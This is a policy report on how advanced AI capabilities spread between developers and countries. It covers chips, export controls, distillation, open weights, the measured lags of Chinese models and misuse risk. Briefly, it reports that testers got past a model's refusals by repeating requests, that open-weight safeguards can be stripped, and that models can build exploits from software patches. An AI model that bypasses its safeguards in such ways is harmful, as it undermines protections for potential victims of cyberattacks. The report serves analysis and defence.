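# The rapid spread of advanced AI, weak coordination and the division of technology into rival blocs

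## What is spreading, and the terms used to describe it

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) spreads when an ability that one developer reaches first becomes available to others, such as rival companies, foreign governments, small firms and criminal groups. Policy writers also call this spread proliferation. It has become a foreign policy issue because the United States and China build most of the leading AI models, and each is assembling its own supply chain and asking other countries to rely on it. No agreement binds all the states and companies involved.

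Advanced AI can spread from one country to another through chips, computing time, files or logins. A government that can block shipments of chips may be unable to stop the transfer of files.

### The AI stack

The AI stack is the set of layers that AI depends on, from mines and power stations up to the applications people use. Analysts divide it differently. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* counts eight layers, including telecoms networks and connected devices such as drones and robots. The table uses a shorter list and splits models into two kinds because the two behave so differently.

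| Layer | Can officials count it? | Can customs officers stop it? | Can others copy it at no cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals | Yes, by weight | Yes, less easily inside finished goods | No |
| Energy | Yes, in gigawatts | Seldom relevant, since most stays in the country | No |
| Chips and chipmaking machines | Yes, by unit and computing power | Yes, smuggling aside | No |
| Data centres and cloud | Buildings, yes; customers, only through the operator | Hardware, yes; rented computing time, no | No |
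| Closed models | Only through the provider's records | No, but the provider can cut off access | No, unless the file leaks |
| Open-weight models | Downloads, but not copies in use | No | Yes |
| Applications and standards | Users, roughly | No, though a government can ban a product | Standards, yes; applications, in part |

The minerals layer includes parts made from minerals, such as magnets and batteries. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials, according to Rhodium Group, and controls about 79 percent of germanium production. Germanium goes into the glass cores of fibre-optic cable, which AI data centres use in bulk. It is a choke point, an input that few suppliers control and that others cannot quickly replace, and China restricted its export in 2023 in response to US limits on chips. Metals are harder to trace once they are part of a product. In October 2025 China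 announced a licence requirement for magnets and related goods made anywhere in the world with as little as 0.1 percent of certain Chinese rare earths. China soon postponed the rule by a year, and Rhodium Group thinks such a rule may be impossible to enforce at scale.

Electricity mostly stays where it is generated, though turbines and grid equipment cross borders. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China will have enough power for 280 gigawatts of data centres running US hardware, more than double the projected US capacity. But Huawei's flagship AI system needs 2.5 times as much electricity as a comparable one from the US chip designer Nvidia to do the same work, so with Huawei's systems that power would do only as much work as about 110 gigawatts of data centres running US hardware.

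AI chips are specialised processors that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. The capacity they provide is called compute. Nvidia designs most of the best-known chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold roughly 85 percent of the market for the fast memory the chips need, and Micron of the United States has the rest. ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan are among the few makers of the production machines. These machines need spare parts and servicing for years, so their makers keep some control over them after the sale. China has its own designer, Huawei, and its own manufacturer, SMIC, but TSMC's capacity for its more advanced generations of chips is over 11 times what the two Chinese firms have at the older 7-nanometre generation. Chips are the easiest of the layers to count. Nvidia shipped 6 million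 of its Blackwell chips in the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025, and the US government sets licence thresholds using a measure of a chip's computing power called total processing performance (TPP).

Data centres house the chips, and cloud companies rent them out. Rhodium Group cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States held 75 percent of the world's AI compute in April 2025 and China 15 percent. Customers anywhere can use chips in someone else's data centre without owning them, usually by renting. Lawyers call this remote access. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), US officials had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules, since the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

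A model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. The US companies OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models private and sell access over the internet. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models. These are called open-weight models, and anyone can download and run them, and nobody can recall them. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model files, Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads in 2025 and US models 31 percent.

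Closed models are easier to hold back, but only up to a point. In 2026 Anthropic shut off its Fable 5 model for all users days after launch, when someone found a way round its safeguards and export controls came into play. A rival with an account can still practise distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, without having the stronger model's weights. The US government's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models whose training took 10<sup>26</sup> or more arithmetic operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). Officials announced in May 2025, before most companies had to comply, that they would not enforce the rule.

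Applications are the products through which people use a model. OpenAI's ChatGPT app had almost 995 million monthly users in June 2026, compared with 324 million for Doubao, made by China's ByteDance. Standards are shared technical specifications that become more valuable as more countries use them. For example, Brazil, India and several EU countries signalled in 2025 that they would follow China in giving the upper part of the 6 GHz radio band to mobile networks, while the United States reserves the whole band for Wi-Fi. Equipment makers design for whichever choice has the larger market.

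### Spread and adoption

Writers on AI policy use "diffusion" for two different things. In the AI Diffusion Rule's name, it meant the movement of chips and model weights to other countries. In Microsoft's Global AI Diffusion Report, it means the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI tool in a given period. EFE's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) gives this definition and puts the world figure at 18.8 percent for the second quarter of 2026. To avoid confusion, this report uses "spread" to mean that more actors become able to build, run or obtain AI of a given level, and "adoption" to mean the use of AI across an economy, a government or an army.

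A country can lead in developing AI models and lag in adopting them. The United States is home to the most capable models, but it ranked 21st in adoption in the first quarter of 2026, with 31.3 percent of its working-age population using AI, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The United Arab Emirates ranked first with 70.1 percent, although only the United States and China had released ten or more notable models in 2025.

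Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has developed a theory of national power based on the adoption of technology. It focuses on general-purpose technologies, which can raise productivity in almost every industry. Ding counts AI among them, along with the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Their benefits take time to appear because firms have to reorganise first. In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, a 2024 interview on the podcast The New Bazaar, Ding describes factory owners who replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts, and gained little. Productivity rose once they powered each machine separately and rearranged the factory floor.

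In *The Innovation Fallacy*, Ding (2024) argues that several advanced economies usually contribute to an invention, so they differ in how widely they use it, and that wide use depends more on having many competent engineers than a few brilliant ones. Ding supports this with two historical examples. Britain's rivals had better higher technical education during the First Industrial Revolution, but Britain taught applied mechanics to far more people. The United States did not build the most sophisticated machinery of the late nineteenth century, but by 1907 it had more than twice as much installed horsepower per manufacturing worker as Britain or Germany.

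Ding calls strong invention with weak adoption a diffusion deficit. The Soviet Union had one, and in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Ding (2023) argued that China had one too. Ding sorted the indicators in a 2020 global innovation index into innovation and adoption capacity. China's average world rank was 13.8 on innovation and 47.2 on adoption, while the US averages were 11.9 and 26.9.

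Ding's historical argument has held up better than the assessment of China. Ding quoted a judgement that Chinese language models trailed by years, but the gap is now months. China has since made adoption a national campaign. It aims for 70 percent penetration for AI devices, agents and applications by 2027, a target that Rhodium Group finds too vague to measure. In the podcast, Ding acknowledges a deeper objection to the historical argument, which is that AI may speed up AI research, so an early lead could compound in a way that a lead in electric motors never did. If so, being first matters much more than the earlier cases suggest. Ding still expects adoption to take decades, because people will have to supervise the systems and reorganise their work around them.

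Ding's theory concerns long-run economic growth, though some readers claim more for it than Ding does. Ding told the senators that invention may deserve more weight where military power or control of supply chains is at stake. This is why a government can want to slow the spread of AI and speed up its adoption at the same time. It may fear what a rival's army or hackers would do with a frontier model, and so try to stop them from getting the means to build one. It also wants its own factories, hospitals and ministries to use AI as widely as possible, and would like its allies to do the same with its companies' products.

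A government may not be able to slow the spread for long. Masoud (2026) recounts in *Diffuse and Democratize* that Britain tried to stop skilled steam engineers from emigrating and largely failed. Ding concludes from the history that the United States will not be able to cut China off from AI. But a government may settle for delay. Hao Chen, a Harvard researcher who also regards adoption as the real contest, says in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* that US policy has slowed the leading Chinese labs but may harm US interests in the long run.

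### Three cases

If a ministry subscribes to a foreign chatbot and its civil servants use it in their work, that is adoption. It is also a weak kind of spread. The ministry obtains a capability it could not build, but the provider keeps the weights, sees how the ministry uses the service, and can refuse a request or close the account.

A start-up that downloads open weights is in a stronger position because it can run the model on its own or rented chips, alter it, and keep it for good. Capability has spread once the download finishes, even if the start-up never launches a product and adoption stays at zero. For example, when Hugging Face detected a break-in on its platform in 2026, it first tried to use commercial closed models to respond, but their safety guardrails blocked the requests. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on its own machines and contained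 the attack. However, a start-up that has downloaded open weights cannot make the next, better model itself and depends on someone else to publish it.

A state that trains its own frontier model can do that too. This is the fullest form of spread, though there may be very little adoption if the model serves only an intelligence agency. It is by far the most expensive route. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest US models had 800 billion active parameters (those that take part in each calculation), while Chinese developers were limited to tens of billions because they lacked compute. Limits on chips therefore heavily constrain the state but barely affect the start-up, which needs only enough hardware to run a finished model. The ministry needs no AI chips at all.

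### Export controls

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or users. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls on chips. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its user, its intended use and what the exporter knows about that use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that exporters have to clear up warning signs before shipping, such as a data centre that will not give enough information about its customers. Officials judge applications under a stated presumption of approval or of denial, and exceptions let some shipments go without an application. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025),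 the AI Diffusion Rule had an exception for close allies, a presumption of approval up to a cap for many other countries, and a presumption of denial for the most sensitive ones.

### Key dates

The United States issued its first major controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. It published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, and DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 later that month. Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains, began in December 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026.

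## How AI capabilities pass from one developer to others, and how fast

When one developer reaches a new level of AI capability, others can follow by training a comparable model themselves, which gets cheaper every year, or by taking something from the leader, such as its model's weights or answers, its methods or its staff. By most measurements in 2026, the best open-weight and Chinese models were between three and eight months behind the best public US models.

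### Falling training costs

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe what happens as training gets cheaper. Their central quantity is compute efficiency, meaning how much model performance a dollar of training compute buys. Hardware converts dollars into arithmetic operations, and algorithms convert operations into performance. If *i* is the investment, *f*<sub>h</sub> the conversion that hardware makes and *f*<sub>a</sub> the conversion that algorithms make, the performance *p* of the finished model is

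*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*))

Each year, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given investment yields higher performance, so the richest developer moves ahead while the others reach its earlier level.

Pilz and colleagues give an example with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, whose budgets never change. At first none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to train one, then the company, and finally the individual. By that time the large investor and the company can train models with capabilities well beyond X.

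Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of training a model with a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $111 million after two years and $12 million after four. A leading developer that spends another $1 billion after two years will get a model that would have cost $9 billion at the start.

The real rate was probably a little higher, at least until 2022. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips doubled in operations per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, those rates cut costs about 3.6-fold a year. Actual prices fell at a similar pace. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million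 to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. At 3.6-fold a year, the cost of the $1 billion run would fall to about $79 million after two years and $6 million after four. These figures are old and mostly concern image recognition, so they are only a rough guide to today's language models.

Leading developers widen their lead when they increase their training budgets. OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on training GPT-4, over 20 times the estimate for GPT-3. They also keep their best algorithms to themselves, which widens the lead further because followers miss part of the efficiency gain. The lead shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Classifiers have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so further spending improves them very little.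 But where the aim is to beat an opponent, as in trading or litigation, even a slight lead can stay valuable.

Falling costs alone would spread AI capabilities fairly slowly. If training costs fall 3.6-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training budget would need about 22 months to match a given model. But DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering. R1 took about a tenth of the compute used to train o1, according to a speculative estimate in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Either costs now fall much faster than they did before 2023, or followers get a good deal of help from the leaders' work.

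### Whether labs with a tenth of the compute can keep up

In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho assesses how far that help can go. A tenfold gap in compute is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A lab with that much less compute can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models. Ho asks whether each of these helps the poorer lab more than the richer one, because a new technique that halves everyone's costs leaves the gap at tenfold.

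Invention doesn't seem to explain how labs with less compute keep up. Scarcity pushes labs to economise, and DeepSeek has found several clever ways to save compute. But researchers need compute to try out ideas, and AI labs spend most of theirs on experiments. Some advances, including the transformer, the design behind modern language models, also save more compute at larger scale. Ho thinks the richer labs are, if anything, likely to find new methods faster. The remaining explanations are copying and distillation.

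### Published ideas and staff moves

Developers gain know-how from papers and new recruits, and sometimes learn only that something can be done. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, with little public information about it. Several labs built reasoning models within months of the release of OpenAI's o1.

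Leading labs now publish much less than they did. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues observed that by then efficiency gains were spreading mainly through people changing jobs. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, describes another route, in which Silicon Valley researchers chat with friends after work about their models' latest technical secrets. Lambert, who builds open models at the US institute Ai2, adds that Chinese labs share more deliberately, each building on its peers' innovations.

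Learning another lab's methods does not provide the compute to use them, though. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep working in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for research. The leaders can also copy from others, especially from labs that publish their models. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying does much to offset a tenfold gap in compute.

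Researchers mostly move towards the leaders. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites research on 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at US institutions in 2025. Pay is one reason, though estimates of the difference vary a lot. Qian puts salaries at Chinese labs at roughly an eighth of those at US labs, while Epoch AI gives about $350,000 a year for junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Counting how many researchers stay may miss the people who matter most. Yang Zhilin, who runs the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, both returned to China from the United States.

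Capabilities spread more slowly through staff moves when labs keep their work secret and when researchers have good reasons to stay. Qian points out that researchers at Chinese labs have less freedom to try new ideas because compute is scarce, so limits on chips may also help US labs keep their staff.

### Distillation

A trailing developer can distil a closed model by sending it many questions through ordinary accounts and training its own model on the answers. Its model picks up much of the closed model's behaviour, but the developer does not learn the methods used to build the closed model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

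The evidence on how much distillation helps is patchy. Some of the clearest comes from smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen family that were trained on R1's outputs. Epoch AI estimated how much compute ordinary training would have needed to reach the same scores. Distillation reduced the compute needed by a factor of 100 or more on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only several-fold on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Small distilled models also fall further behind R1 on the harder test. One with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8 percent on MATH, compared with R1's 97.3 percent, but 49.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with R1's 71.5 percent.

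Broader comparisons also suggest that distillation reduces the resources a model needs several-fold. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training data, although distillation was only part of how it was trained. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet human voters preferred the larger model only about 56 percent of the time. Distillation also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

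Ho tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but probably does not close it, even when combined with copied methods. On the cost figures above, a threefold saving would cut the wait from 22 months to about 11. That is still longer than most measured lags, which again suggests that costs are falling faster than the old rates.

Distillation has other limits. Distilled models can do well on particular benchmarks but worse elsewhere, such as on questions that require broad factual knowledge. Much recent progress in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and a lab has to build the practice tasks and pay for that training itself. Lambert expects distillation to matter less for this reason. In July 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 did well on coding but poorly on developing cyberattacks, according to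 The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The limits of distillation may explain this gap, possibly because closed models refuse many requests for help with cyberattacks, which leaves a follower little to copy.

Providers can slow distillation by checking who their customers are, watching for suspicious patterns of use and hiding a model's reasoning so that customers see only the answer. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026. Tom's Hardware notes that hidden reasoning is reportedly now a problem for DeepSeek. Providers can also keep their best model off the market.

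### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives others the whole finished model and the ability to remove its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that once others hold the weights, the developer can no longer monitor use or ban users. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but users can often undo it. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of the institute's test tasks, the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

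A developer that downloads an open model may still be unable to reproduce it or run it. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases, and none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a set-up with 64 or more AI chips for running them. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top open model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A small company therefore has to rent a lot of hardware or settle for a weaker model.

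The hardware needed for a given level of capability also shrinks over time. Models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier, according to an August 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Prices fall too. AISI spent roughly $85 on one run of a simulated network attack with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and estimated that a run would cost $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released four months later.

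Only the developer can limit the spread of capabilities through open models, by not publishing them, and developers have changed their policies in both directions. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open models "the path forward" in 2024, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly preparing a closed model, with open versions to follow eventually. Alibaba has also shown signs of moving toward closed models. Baidu, however, gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's R1 came out.

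### Rented compute

A lab that rents the best chips still needs its own researchers and methods, and the data centre operator can end the contract. Data centres elsewhere in Asia have rented computing capacity to Chinese developers for some time. After the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on these rentals in 2026, Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed releases for lack of advanced chips, and Bloomberg reported surplus capacity in the region, according to Tom's Hardware. Both reports suggest that Chinese labs had relied heavily on rented chips.

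This channel would slow further if data centre operators checked their customers more closely. But a lab that loses its rented chips can keep the models it has already trained, so the loss would affect its next generation of models. The lab can also look for other chips, as DeepSeek is doing by adapting its software to Huawei's.

### Theft of weights

Theft would transfer a complete closed frontier model with no lag. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves, but they discuss theft as a risk and give no example. The thieves would not get the team or data needed to build the next model, and they would need many chips to run the stolen one at scale. The main obstacle to theft is the developer's security. The size of the file is another, because if a lab limits how much data can leave its network, transferring a terabyte or more is slow and conspicuous.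 Thieves would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so published measurements of the lag would probably miss it.

### Measured lags

Analysts usually measure a lag by taking a follower's model and finding how much earlier a leading model first reached the same score. The time followers will take to match today's frontier has to be forecast, and it can be much longer than the measured lag.

Epoch AI measures AI capabilities mainly with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. At times there was no gap, as in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the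 average gap since January at four months. On the same index, Chinese models have trailed US models by about seven months on average since 2023. This gap is larger partly because Meta, a US company, used to make the leading open models.

The four-month figure is based on a lenient test of whether open models had caught up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If Epoch AI had required the open model to score higher outright, the lag would have been six months. The gap in points implies a similar lag of about seven months, since open models were 8 points behind and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since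 the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI.

Mozilla used a different measure and got 4.4 months. It started from data from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported a longer lag. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them non-public, and found it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI uses a method from educational testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, and the probability that a model solves a task depends on the difference between the two. On this measure, the best US models have tended to lead the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months.

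Governments watch cyber capabilities especially closely, because the lag is the time defenders have to prepare. In July 2026 AISI reported that GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on a set of 70 short tasks. In simulated attacks on whole networks, which require a model to plan and carry out many steps unaided, it matched a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months in most of 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its cyber index.

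However, a lag measured in months does not show how large the gap in ability is. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that UK AISI had seen. An open model that matched February's frontier in June had a lag of four months, regardless of how large April's advances were. Test results for Kimi K3 show how large the difference in ability was. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run any code it chose on the target, while the best US models did so on about 20 of the flaws.

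### Why the measurements disagree

The same model can look almost level with the frontier or well behind it, depending on the estimate. The table gives a short and a long estimate for three Chinese open-weight models. Some figures come from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), each by an independent analyst writing under an online name. Another comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The Intelligence Index is a composite score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

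| Model, release in 2026 | Short estimate of the lag | Long estimate of the lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | 2 months, on benchmarks DeepSeek chose | 8 months, on CAISI's benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2, June | 3.4 months, on the Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 6 months, on CAISI's benchmarks |
| Kimi K3, July | 1.5 months, on the Intelligence Index (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months, on a preliminary ECI score (scaling01) |

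One reason is the mix of tasks, since an index with a lot of coding in it will show followers catching up. Tests of agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index when scaling01 examined it, and Chinese models are strong at coding. The company Doubleword compared open and closed models on 18 benchmarks in *Prediction*. The average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months, but it fell from 15 months to one or two on coding and grew moderately on most other benchmarks.

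Results also depend on whether developers can see the test in advance. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and Epoch AI thinks their developers may tune them more aggressively to public ones. Zhipu, for example, placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But in CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, while the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60 percent in CAISI's earlier tests.

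CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI shows a widening gap while the Intelligence Index shows a fairly steady one, and suggests that a political agenda may explain the difference. But CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, and Epoch AI has also found that public tests make open models look better than they are. CAISI's longer estimate of the lag is probably closer to the truth for general ability, though the shorter estimate may be more relevant to a user who mainly wants code.

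The tests behind an index also change. In April 2026, the best open models scored 54 on the Intelligence Index and GPT-5.5 scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The gap had tripled from 6 points to 18, but the two figures are not comparable because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in between.

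The engineer Sebastian Raschka avoids this problem by using one early version of an Artificial Analysis index throughout. On that version, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model released 64 days earlier, and most leading open models since 2024 have been two to six months behind proprietary models, according to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. The weakness of a fixed index is that developers have had longer to prepare for its tests.

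There are so many ways to measure the gap that people can find support for almost any trend. In the summer of 2026 five strong Chinese models came out in eight weeks, and Business Standard's *China's AI advance creates 'death zone' for rival US model makers* quotes an analyst who thought China now had a repeatable system for getting close to the frontier. By November Tom's Hardware was warning of a lag of up to nine months, though that was mostly a projection from the limits on rented chips and distillation. Lambert had already noticed that every four to six months a new open model sets off talk that the gap is closing, yet the gap stays at about six months. Part of the swing comes from how the lag is measured, because it is shortest on the day a follower releases a model and grows until the next release.

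### Models that the leaders hold back

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and leading labs do not release everything they have. Anthropic gave its employees access to Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. Mythos Preview was well ahead of the models on general sale. In CAISI's tests, it scored 57 percent on developing attacks from known software flaws, compared with 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21 percent for GLM-5.2.

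scaling01 estimated how long Chinese developers would take to catch up with it. Mythos Preview had no official ECI score, so scaling01 converted one that Anthropic had published on its own version of the index and got 161. The preliminary figure for Kimi K3 was 155.5. If past trends continue, Chinese models will reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, or in late December 2026 if Moonshot and Zhipu keep up their own faster pace. Either date implies a much longer lag than the four to five months that scaling01 measured for Kimi K3. Employees' earlier access adds about six weeks more.

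When leading developers withhold their strongest models, followers can look closer than they are. In July 2026, when Kimi K3 seemed to have almost caught up, scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained stronger models. At least one of the models scaling01 named, Claude Fable 5.1, was on a public leaderboard by September. Chinese labs may also hold models back, but most known examples are American.

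Withholding a model can also lengthen the real lag. Followers cannot distil a model they cannot query, so they have to copy an older one. Meanwhile, the leader can use its best model to speed up its own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged this gain perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. That could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. But withholding a model does not stop training costs from falling or researchers from changing jobs.

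## The argument that rapid spread is dangerous, and the objections to it

Followers trail the leaders by a few months, which matters for security only if they gain something dangerous when they catch up. The argument that they do has four premises.

1. Some AI capabilities let a small group do great harm.
2. These capabilities reach many actors soon after they first appear.
3. Defences and institutions adapt more slowly than that.
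4. Some of those actors will use the capabilities badly or carelessly.

On this argument, faster spread increases expected harm, which is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its size. But spread also equips defenders, so the conclusion follows only if attackers gain more from wide access than defenders do, or can act on it sooner. Whether they can differs between biology and computer security, the two fields that writers on misuse discuss most.

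### Harm by small groups

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, but only 77, chosen at random, could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests.

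Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) finished the three core tasks, so AI made no significant difference to the main result. It may have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69 percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent in the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

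This is weak evidence that AI is safe in novices' hands. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models date from mid-2025, and developers have released several generations since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. On the other hand, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which are among the hardest parts of a real attack. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that text is a poor way to teach manual skills. A model that knows more biology may not remove that obstacle.

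The evidence is stronger for attacks on software, which take no manual skill. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. According to Anthropic, frontier models have largely removed what used to be the main obstacle to this kind of work, a shortage of experts.

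An attacker who can break into a browser still needs many more steps to cause a disaster such as bringing down a power grid. The simulated networks that AISI uses to test models also have no active defenders and few of the security tools that a well-run company would have, but many real networks are not well run. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan oppose strict limits on AI, yet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* they accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. AI can plausibly help a small group seriously damage such organisations, but the public evidence that it can help novices cause mass death with a biological virus is thin and out of date.

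### How soon many actors get access

The policy researcher Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that whether a government can stretch the usual lag of three to eight months depends on what it is trying to control. Some policies aim at the frontier, meaning whatever systems are most advanced at the time. Those systems need huge clusters of chips, which officials can track. Other policies aim at a fixed level of capability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack a power grid, and falling costs put that level within reach of more and more people.

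Preventing misuse means controlling a fixed level of capability, because a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one in the world. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin by monitoring enrichment plants and end up monitoring anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

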